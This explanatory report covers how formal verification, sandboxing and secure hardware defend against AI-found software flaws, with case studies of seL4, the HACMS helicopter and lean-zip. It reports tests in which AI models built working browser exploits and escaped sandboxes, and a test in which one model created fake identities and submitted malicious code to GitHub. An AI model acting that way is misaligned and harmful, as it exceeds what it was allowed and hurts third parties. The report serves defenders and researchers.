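# Formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware as defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks

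## What the three defences promise and what AI has changed about attacks

Computer security has mostly meant fixing mistakes in programs after someone finds them. The maker corrects the program and users install the correction, with luck before an attacker exploits the mistake. Formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware depend less on installing corrections in time. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. Secure hardware stores a secret or enforces a rule in a device, or a part of the processor, that ordinary software cannot alter. All three ideas are decades old, but they are attracting new interest because AI systems can now find mistakes in software and turn them into attacks cheaply and in large numbers.

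### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain control, steal or cause damage. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, and often harder. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so a serious attack often needs an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in turn. For example, an attacker might use one flaw to take over the part of a browser that displays web pages, and another to reach the rest of the machine. A patch is the corrected code, and it protects only the computers that have it installed.

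Many of the worst flaws break memory safety, the property that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. A program that writes in the wrong place may overwrite data that determines what the computer does next, and an attacker who controls those bytes can sometimes choose what that is. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, leave memory safety to the programmer. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) enforces memory safety rules, except in passages where the programmer switches them off.

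The standard automatic way to find such flaws is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but only those triggered by the inputs it generates. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, still found a 16-year-old flaw in it. The program fails only on a video frame cut into tens of thousands of pieces. Real video uses a handful, and years of fuzzing had never generated such a frame. An AI model can also look for flaws by reading the code. Anthropic describes its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 doing this much as a human researcher would, for example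 by looking at past fixes and searching for similar mistakes that remained unfixed.

### Where each defence acts

Take a program that opens pictures from the internet, and suppose its author has made a memory mistake that a malicious picture can trigger.

Trying to prove memory safety would have shown the author the mistake before release, because the proof would have failed. A proof rules out only the stated class of flaw.

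A sandbox limits the damage an attacker can do through a flaw in a program, but it doesn't remove the flaw. For example, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed picture program can only read one picture and draw in one window. To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself. A virtual machine applies the same idea to a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a virtual machine monitor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Cloud companies rely on it to rent parts of the same computer to customers who have no reason to trust one another.

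Secure hardware takes several forms. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that holds secret keys and uses them on request without releasing them. An attacker who controls the computer connected to it can make the HSM sign documents during the break-in, but cannot copy the key to keep signing afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to hide code and data even from the machine's operator. It usually comes with remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of what software it is running, which a remote party can check before sending secrets. Some processors also enforce a memory rule directly, so a forbidden write stops the program even if its source code permits it. Secrets kept inside hardware can still leak through side channels, which are timing, power use or other physical effects rather than the program's outputs.

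### A proof about one line of code

Of the three, proof is the hardest to picture, and a very small example goes a long way. Consider a routine that stores a value *v* at position *i* of an array, a row of *n* one-byte memory cells numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. Its body is a single line:

*a*[*i*] := *v*

If the row begins at memory address *b*, the machine writes to address *b* + *i*. The instruction does not check whether that address is inside the row. With *n* = 10 and *i* = 10, it overwrites whatever is stored immediately after the row.

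Before proving anything, somebody has to state what the routine may assume and what it must achieve.

- **Precondition:** 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, and the addresses from *b* to *b* + *n* − 1 belong to the array.
- **Property to prove:** the routine changes address *b* + *i* and no other, and that address lies between *b* and *b* + *n* − 1.

The line writes to only one address, which proves the first half. For the second, 0 ≤ *i* gives *b* ≤ *b* + *i*, so the write cannot land before the array. Because *i* is a whole number smaller than *n*, it is at most *n* − 1, so *b* + *i* ≤ *b* + *n* − 1 and the write cannot land after the array either. On a real machine, the proof must also rule out wraparound, where a sum that grows too large becomes a small number. That cannot happen here because *b* + *i* is no larger than *b* + *n* − 1, which is a valid address.

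That is the whole proof. It uses no particular values of *i* or *n*, so it holds for every pair that satisfies the precondition, including pairs that nobody has tested. If *i* and *n* are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 18 billion billion. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all, so a tester has to sample.

Someone still has to make sure that the precondition holds. One way is to prove that *i* is in range everywhere the program uses the routine. Another is to add a check to the routine so that it writes only if 0 ≤ *i* and *i* < *n* and otherwise reports an error. If the programmer mistakenly types *i* ≤ *n* instead of *i* < *n*, the routine is wrong for exactly one value of *i* for any given *n*, and a random 32-bit number hits that value about once in four billion tries. A good fuzzer deliberately tries boundary values and would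 probably catch this mistake, but it would have much more difficulty finding a bad case that depends on several values at once. A proof attempt fails immediately at the faulty case, *i* = *n*, because the proof requires *i* ≤ *n* − 1 and the check guarantees only *i* ≤ *n*.

The precondition and the property together form the specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Formal verification is proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input and run the specification covers. For real software, the proof takes thousands of steps, too many to check by eye, so people write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle whose small core checks every step. The core rejects any step that does not follow, so people do not have to rely on the author's skill or honesty.

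The guarantee is limited by its specification and its trusted computing base. The specification above does not require *v* to be the right value or the caller to be authorised to write it, so a routine that stores a stranger's password in the correct cell satisfies it. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. Because the proof here concerns source code, the trusted computing base includes the compiler, the processor that adds *b* and *i*, the core of the proof assistant, and any unproved code elsewhere in the program that could shrink the array between the check and the write. Engineers can shorten this list by proving some of the items on it correct, but they can never eliminate it. Sandboxes and secure hardware have trusted computing bases too. A virtual machine's isolation depends on its monitor being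 correct, and the owner of an HSM trusts the device's software and the company that built it.

### What AI changed in 2026

Until recently, few people could build an exploit, which protected a lot of flawed software. Anthropic's figures from April 2026 show how fast that protection is disappearing. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript code in web pages. When Anthropic's researchers asked the same model to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, on the same task, produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. Firefox 148 had already fixed all of these flaws.

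Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanies the new model, describes 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript in a web page cannot do. The test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's process sandbox or other defences, so it measured only the first stage of an exploit chain. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The 181 therefore reflects how reliably the model exploited flaws more than how many different flaws it could exploit, although Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

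Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls and has a reputation for careful code. The flaw let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. Part of the mistake resembled the faulty array check above, because the code checked that one end of a range was within bounds but didn't check the other. Finding the flaw took a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. The human input to each run was roughly a paragraph asking the model to find a security flaw.

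AI has reduced the skill as well as the labour needed for attacks. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked a model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Anthropic's researchers also describe an exploit chain that escaped a browser's sandboxes, and a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that the model could not turn into a working exploit.

Later models have already surpassed these results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, repeats the Firefox test, on which scores now have little room to improve.

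| Model | Working Firefox exploits | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | several hundred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 250 |

A second test in the same document measured finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Anthropic gave its models about 830 starting points in 228 fully patched open-source projects and asked them to find a flaw and take it as far as they could. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found something in roughly 80 per cent of trials. Complete control of what the program did next was rarer, with 4 cases for Opus 5, 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. A third test used known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the engine's own protections switched on. Mythos 5.1, given the patch as a guide, reached full control in 222 of 410 runs.

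Nearly all of this concerns memory flaws, partly because an automatic tool can confirm that a program has touched the wrong memory, so researchers waste no time on false alarms. The newest findings suggest that memory-safe languages may address less of the threat than this focus implies. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched for logic bugs, in which a program stays within its own memory and still does the wrong thing, and found flaws in macOS, Caliptra, eBPF and the Rust compiler. Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip used to verify the software running on it. eBPF runs small programs inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) after an automatic safety check. The Rust compiler enforces Rust's memory rules. Caliptra, eBPF and the Rust compiler are therefore each part of the trusted computing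 base of some defences.

Anthropic restricts who can use its models this way. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets the November model with safeguards against misuse, and organisations doing cybersecurity research can apply for the version without them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review for American policymakers, predicts that such limits will gain little more than time, because equally capable models will become available elsewhere, including some that anyone can download.

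### Why patching strains

AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, but the benefits do not cancel out because defenders still have to repair what it finds. They must confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it, and persuade thousands or millions of people to install it. According to the National Academies, attackers can easily compress their work into fewer and faster steps, while defenders find this harder because their work runs through many teams and systems.

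There is already a backlog of AI-discovered flaws waiting to be patched. ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale* summarises Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic rated 6,200 of them as high or critical in severity. It had passed 1,600 on to the software's maintainers, who had patched about 100. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly additions to the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code on the victim's machine remotely.

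Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out which flaw was fixed, and attack everyone who has not installed the patch. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks for each flaw. Mythos Preview did it without help, starting from a catalogue number and a pointer to the repaired code, so Carlini and colleagues advise everyone to install security updates faster. People who patch late remain exposed even when researchers find a flaw before attackers do. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) recounts how AI-assisted research uncovered a critical flaw in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program, and attackers were exploiting it by October.

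Faster patching carries its own risk, because a patch is new code and new code can break things. In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, American air traffic and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report for the Associated Press that the government and several of the companies saw no sign of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Most of these outages are weak evidence about AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI as the cause.

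An internal NSA network for classified information went down on 17 November. A month earlier, after AI had helped to find sweeping flaws in PHP, a language used by websites around the world, the authorities had urged everyone to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency spoke only of "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account, since installing patches is maintenance. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) gives his account some weaker support by relaying a newspaper story, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA and bank executives had told members of Congress much the same. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical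 systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime.

Organisations that patch slowly stay exposed, while patching quickly sometimes causes outages. Informed people disagree about how long this problem will last. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzing, because developers will run the same AI models on new code before releasing it. NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarises Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson's argument that neither automated patching nor safeguards on AI models will be enough, and that the lasting answer is software built from the start on memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification. Much depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. It plausibly could for a small program that rarely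 changes, but that looks much less likely for a browser that gains new code every week or for ageing business systems. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) observes that owners already struggle to upgrade such systems.

### Attacker, author and inmate

AI plays three roles in the cases that follow, and a defence that works against one may do little about another.

In the exploits described above, AI is a tool used by an attacker outside the system. It lets the attacker search quickly and persistently for weaknesses that the guarantee doesn't cover. A proof of memory safety stays true however many attacks an AI attempts, so the attacker turns to the compiler, nearby unproved code or gaps in the specification.

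AI also writes code and, increasingly, proofs about code. Anthropic says that its November model took 30 hours to write the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Machine-written proofs are less alarming than they sound, because the core of a proof assistant checks them exactly as it checks a person's. The weak point is the specification. Suppose an AI writes the array routine, the specification and the proof, and the specification requires only that the routine change nothing outside the array. A routine that does nothing would meet that requirement. The proof would be valid but worthless, and a person would have to read the specification to notice.

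Finally, AI can be the program that needs containing. An AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools on its own, starts inside the sandbox with working tools and perhaps a network connection. If the sandbox allows too much, the agent can do harm without exploiting any flaw. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, escapes from sandboxes less often in controlled tests. This reflects how the model tends to behave, and the same sandbox would be no stronger against a model that tried harder to escape.

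## The seL4 kernel and the helicopter it protected

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, written by a research group in Sydney. In 2009 the group finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel. seL4 has since run in drones, electric cars and military systems, and professional attackers have tried to break it with the source code in hand. Few proofs about software have a record this long to judge them by.

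### Why a kernel flaw defeats everything above it

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs and carries messages between them. If a payment program and a game run on the same computer, the game cannot read the payment program's memory because the kernel keeps a table of which memory each program may use. An attacker who controls the game and finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to change that table. The attacker could then access the payment program's memory even if the payment program's own code contains no mistakes.

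Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In the overview *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, applies the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems have thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel, so it runs in privileged mode only the code that cannot work anywhere else. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs on top of it. Leaving these services out of the kernel makes seL4 awkward to build on, but it makes a proof feasible. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification a thousand times longer would take a million times the work, although dividing the system into modules would reduce this.

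Programs on seL4 access objects, such as blocks of memory and message channels, through capabilities. A capability is a token, stored by the kernel, that refers to one object and lists what the holder may do with it. A program cannot access an object without a capability for it, so the distribution of capabilities is the system's security policy.

### From the specification down to the machine code

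Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel, all expressed in the proof assistant Isabelle.

- **The abstract specification** is 4,900 lines long. It states what each request to the kernel does, without stating how.
- **The executable specification**, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it first as a working prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and translated it automatically.
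- **The C code** is 8,700 lines that the team wrote by hand for speed and then read into Isabelle, using a mathematical account of what C statements mean.

The proof connects these versions by refinement. A lower version refines a higher one if everything the lower version can do is something the higher version allows. To make this precise, the team treated each version as a machine that moves from state to state, and defined a relation *R* between abstract and concrete states. *R*(*σ*, *s*) means, roughly, that the concrete state *s* is a correct representation of the abstract state *σ*. The proof then has to establish the following for every step the concrete machine can take:

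If *R*(*σ*, *s*) holds and the concrete machine can move from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract machine can move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*σ*′, *s*′) holds.

If the two machines start in matching states, they therefore still match after one step, after two, and after any number.

For example, suppose the abstract state of a simplified scheduler is the set of programs that are ready to run, {A, B, C}, and the specification lets the kernel pick any of them. The concrete state is a group of queues, one for each priority level, and *R* requires the queues to contain exactly the programs in the set. The C code takes the program at the head of the highest-priority non-empty queue, which is B. The abstract machine could also have picked B, so the step has a match. If a bug made the C code run a program D that had already stopped, no abstract step would match, and the proof would fail there.

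Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, which means that many properties proved about that short specification also hold for the C code.

The proof models programs outside the kernel as able to make any change to any memory they can access. This matters a lot for security because it means the theorem covers malicious programs as well as harmless and buggy ones.

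Proving invariants, statements that must be true before and after every request, took about 80 per cent of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. The team proved more than 150 of them. Deleting an object, for example, is safe only if no reference to it remains in memory, and the proof has to show that every other kernel operation preserves the facts on which this depends.

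The theorem implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and cannot be subverted by malformed requests or buffer overflows. It does not imply that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and is much easier to reason about.

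Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before it began in earnest. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or similar mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware used the value 0xFF to report that no interrupt was active, but one place in the code checked for zero.

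In 2009 the team still had to trust the compiler, GCC, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that proves that the machine code GCC produced for seL4 behaves as the C code does, without proving GCC itself correct. The tool relies partly on automatic solvers that give somewhat less assurance than Isabelle, but a bug in GCC can now affect the verified kernel only if the tool fails to catch it.

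### Theorems about what programs can change and learn

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification were bad. The seL4 team therefore went on to prove security properties of the specification, and refinement ensures that they also hold for the code. The team's article *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains these properties in plain terms.

Integrity means that a program can change only what the policy explicitly allows, whatever requests it makes. If the policy gives the game one message channel to the payment program, the game can only put a message in the payment program's buffer and affect whether that program is waiting or running. A supporting theorem, authority confinement, shows that no sequence of requests can give the game more access than the policy allows.

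Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn anything about another program without permission. The confidentiality theorem has stricter conditions, which NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where much of the team worked, lists as no direct memory access by devices, no delivery of interrupts from devices, and fixed communication channels between the separated parts. The theorem also leaves out timing. Two programs that share a processor share its cache, a small fast memory, so one can sometimes infer what the other is doing from how long its own memory reads take. The proof cannot rule out such leaks because its mathematical model has no clock.

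### The cost of the proof

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype, and the proof took about 20. Klein and colleagues attribute roughly nine of those 20 to tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 to seL4 itself. They estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take six person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C.

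The proof also has to change whenever the kernel does. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding a new kind of single-use capability changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke many invariants, and verifying the kernel again took about a year of one person's work. By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million.

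### What the theorems assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors have no proof, and neither do the 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware has to work as its manual describes, including the caches and the tables that translate memory addresses. Heiser adds that "all bets are off" if someone can make the processor misbehave physically, for example by overclocking it or by using Rowhammer, an attack that accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring bits flip.

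A more everyday worry is that a device could overwrite the kernel, which the proof assumes does not happen. A network card can often write straight into memory without involving the processor (direct memory access), so it can overwrite the kernel if its driver gives it the wrong address. Many computers have a component called the IOMMU that limits where devices can write, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the proofs take it into account.

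Someone also has to configure the system correctly. If a designer gives a camera program permission to write to the flight software's memory, seL4 will allow it, as its specification requires. A real system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the team built tools that generate the configuration from a diagram of components and prove that it matches the diagram. Components that are each correct can still combine badly. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, made this the theme of a keynote listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

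The theorems that apply vary by processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. The "fast path" is a hand-optimised route through the kernel for common messages.

| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | yes | no | no |
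| 64-bit Arm, running virtual machines | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path | yes | announced in 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with real-time scheduling | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except the fast path | no | no |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reports the machine-code result for RISC-V, a result the Foundation's list does not include. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the real-time proof for RISC-V both date from 2026. All of these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core. Most modern computers have several cores, and proofs for multicore versions are still in progress. The version for Intel processors, which most servers use, has the weakest guarantee in the table, and the proof does not cover its support for virtual machines.

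### The helicopter

In 2012 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether methods like these could protect real vehicles. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

DARPA also hired a red team of professional attackers to break into both aircraft. They started with the unmodified versions. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory flaws in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

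The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer moves the controls, while the mission computer talks to the ground station, runs the camera and passes commands to the flight computer. All the mission software originally ran as one large program on Linux, so a break-in anywhere gave access to everything. The engineers first moved this program into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. Then they divided it into parts with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a language that enforces memory safety. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine, and the engineers assumed that attackers would get into it.

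The red team had the source code and documentation and sat in on design meetings, according to *DARPA's HACMS Program*, a summary by Fisher, the programme's founder. They tested the vehicles after each of three 18-month phases. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter and failed to break in. DARPA then gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful break-in there. They tried to reach the rest of the aircraft from it, but could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt anything else.

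The last test was a flight, which the project's final report, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), dates to 9 February 2017. The helicopter flew itself with a safety pilot aboard while two attacks ran. An infected USB device, plugged in where maintenance crews normally attach a data drive, tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer. Malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attacks took over some subsystems, but the helicopter finished its course and the pilot never touched the controls. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in any of the formally verified components it assessed.

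The before-and-after comparison is persuasive, because the attackers who took over the original helicopter within an hour then failed for weeks with more information and a head start. It is less clear how much the proof contributed. The engineers also added isolation, a memory-safe language and authentication of commands, and nobody tested the same design on an unproved microkernel. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof, and relied on the mission computer to shield it.

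The kernel's guarantee was also weaker in flight than the publicity suggests. DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". But the helicopter's original mission computer had an Intel-type processor, and the seL4 team's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, published after the flight, lists up-to-date proofs only for 32-bit Arm. If Boeing kept that processor, the kernel that flew was a close variant of the proved one. The quadcopter used an Arm chip, but the version of seL4 that runs virtual machines on that chip still has no integrity proof.

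Cofer and colleagues left some attacks out of scope from the start. They assumed that anyone could jam the radio and that an attacker who stole an authorised user's identity could give any order, including one to crash. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes further attacks that would threaten a drone built this way, and notes that the verified autopilot's guarantee covered only malformed messages.

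In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited people to hack into it. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the red team's six weeks with the source code, and both tests were much smaller than the searches that AI models now run. More searching will not help attackers break the part of the kernel that the proof covers, but it could well help them find flaws in drivers, start-up code and the components around the kernel.

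### Where flaws have turned up

The kernel's history since 2009 fits that expectation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found verified code departing from its specification, or a breach of integrity in code with an integrity proof. The Foundation promotes seL4 and has an interest in this claim, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone could look for a counterexample and publish it. People have, however, found defects in the multicore version, in the Intel virtual machine support, and in every kind of unproved code inside the verified versions, including the start-up code.

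In the second half of 2026 the seL4 Foundation released seL4 17.0.0, which fixed problems, some of them affecting security, in unverified versions of the kernel and in the parts of verified versions that the proofs leave out. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. It did not say how the company found them, though Anthropic's other bug-hunting this year has relied on its models. The announcement mentions no error in the proved code, as one would hope, but a system running a "verified" version of seL4 can still need security updates.

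### AI that writes the proofs

seL4 has also become a standard test of whether AI can do the proving. The task is to take a theorem from the project, hide the human proof and ask a model for a new one, which Isabelle then checks.

Early results were poor. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 proved about a fifth of the theorems in a study called Selene. These theorems were relatively easy, and nearly 40 per cent of them have one-line proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Selene's best average as 27 per cent, on 340 theorems. A project called FVEL used a harder and more complete set, and its specially trained models proved 88 of 1,077 theorems, or 8 per cent.

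In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues presented AutoReal, which proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems with a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. They trained the model on about 200,000 explanations of individual steps in existing proofs, leaving out the proofs of the test theorems. AutoReal receives each theorem with the definitions and earlier results its proof is likely to need, and writes the whole proof in one go.

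He and colleagues reached 77.6 per cent on FVEL's benchmark in July. At each step of a proof, their system's model reads what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps, and Isabelle tries each of them. A separate program repairs steps that Isabelle rejects, and other tools look for counterexamples so that the search does not waste time on false statements. The system continues from the most promising position, and if it gets stuck it hands the remainder to Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover.

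The test sets differ, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but on FVEL's benchmark alone the score rose from 8 to 77.6 per cent. Some of the success may come from memorisation, since seL4's proofs have been online for years and could have been in the underlying models' training data. However, He and colleagues gave one three-step seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading general models of late 2025, with web search switched off. Both failed, partly because they cited results that do not exist. Neither paper tested the much stronger models released since.

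All of these systems start from theorems that people have already stated. The benchmarks also supply the invariants, and finding the right ones was a large part of the work in the original project. He and colleagues also tested their system with people and found that it cut experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8 per cent on average. The same saving would reduce the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proof to a little over two, about what it took to write the kernel, but nobody has yet tried this on a new kernel.

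## Bugs found in and around verified software

In February 2026 AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved much of it correct. They used Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so their theorems are about the same code that Lean compiles and runs. Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described the result in a university lecture titled *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved." Two months later a tester found a memory flaw and a crash in the running program, although every theorem still held.

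### lean-zip under test

lean-zip's main theorem concerns a round trip. For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 1,024³ bytes (a little over a billion), and every compression level *ℓ*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *d*

This lean-zip theorem guarantees that unpacking data packed by lean-zip always succeeds and returns the original data. It does not cover files produced any other way, including those crafted by an attacker, and it sets no limit on time or memory use. Packing and unpacking functions that only copied their input would also satisfy the theorem, so lean-zip needs its further proofs about the compression format and checksums.

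*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the test. The tester removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to zlib, the older C library that lean-zip imitates. The tester then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent without telling it that anything had been proved about the program, in case knowing this made it give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers covering six ways into the program, wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib flaws, and used tools that report invalid memory accesses. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

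They found no memory flaws in the verified code, but they did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that reserves memory and reads files for every compiled Lean program. When a program asked for an enormous array, the runtime added a few bytes for bookkeeping and the sum wrapped around to a small number, so it reserved far too little memory. The proof about the one-line array routine had to rule out the same kind of wraparound. Every version of Lean up to that date had the flaw.

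The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the list of files inside a ZIP archive. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the archive's stated size, so a tiny archive with a stated size of exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the real file. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser. The missing check also let attackers reach the overflow in the runtime, so a single comparison would have protected lean-zip from both problems, but it would not have protected other Lean programs from the overflow.

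The clean result for the verified code is probably due largely to Lean's memory safety, since ordinary Lean code without any theorems would likely have survived most of this test too. The theorems add assurance that the output is correct, but tools that look for crashes and bad memory accesses hardly test that.

The parser's bug was in unverified code, and the runtime's bug was in the trusted computing base. Faults can also arise in a specification, an unfinished proof, the proof checker, or code changed after verification.

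### libcrux and the proofs that nobody ran

libcrux is a library of cryptographic code in Rust, made by a company called Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new American standards for agreeing on keys and signing messages that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, described how Cryspen proved that its ML-KEM code does not crash and computes the right results.

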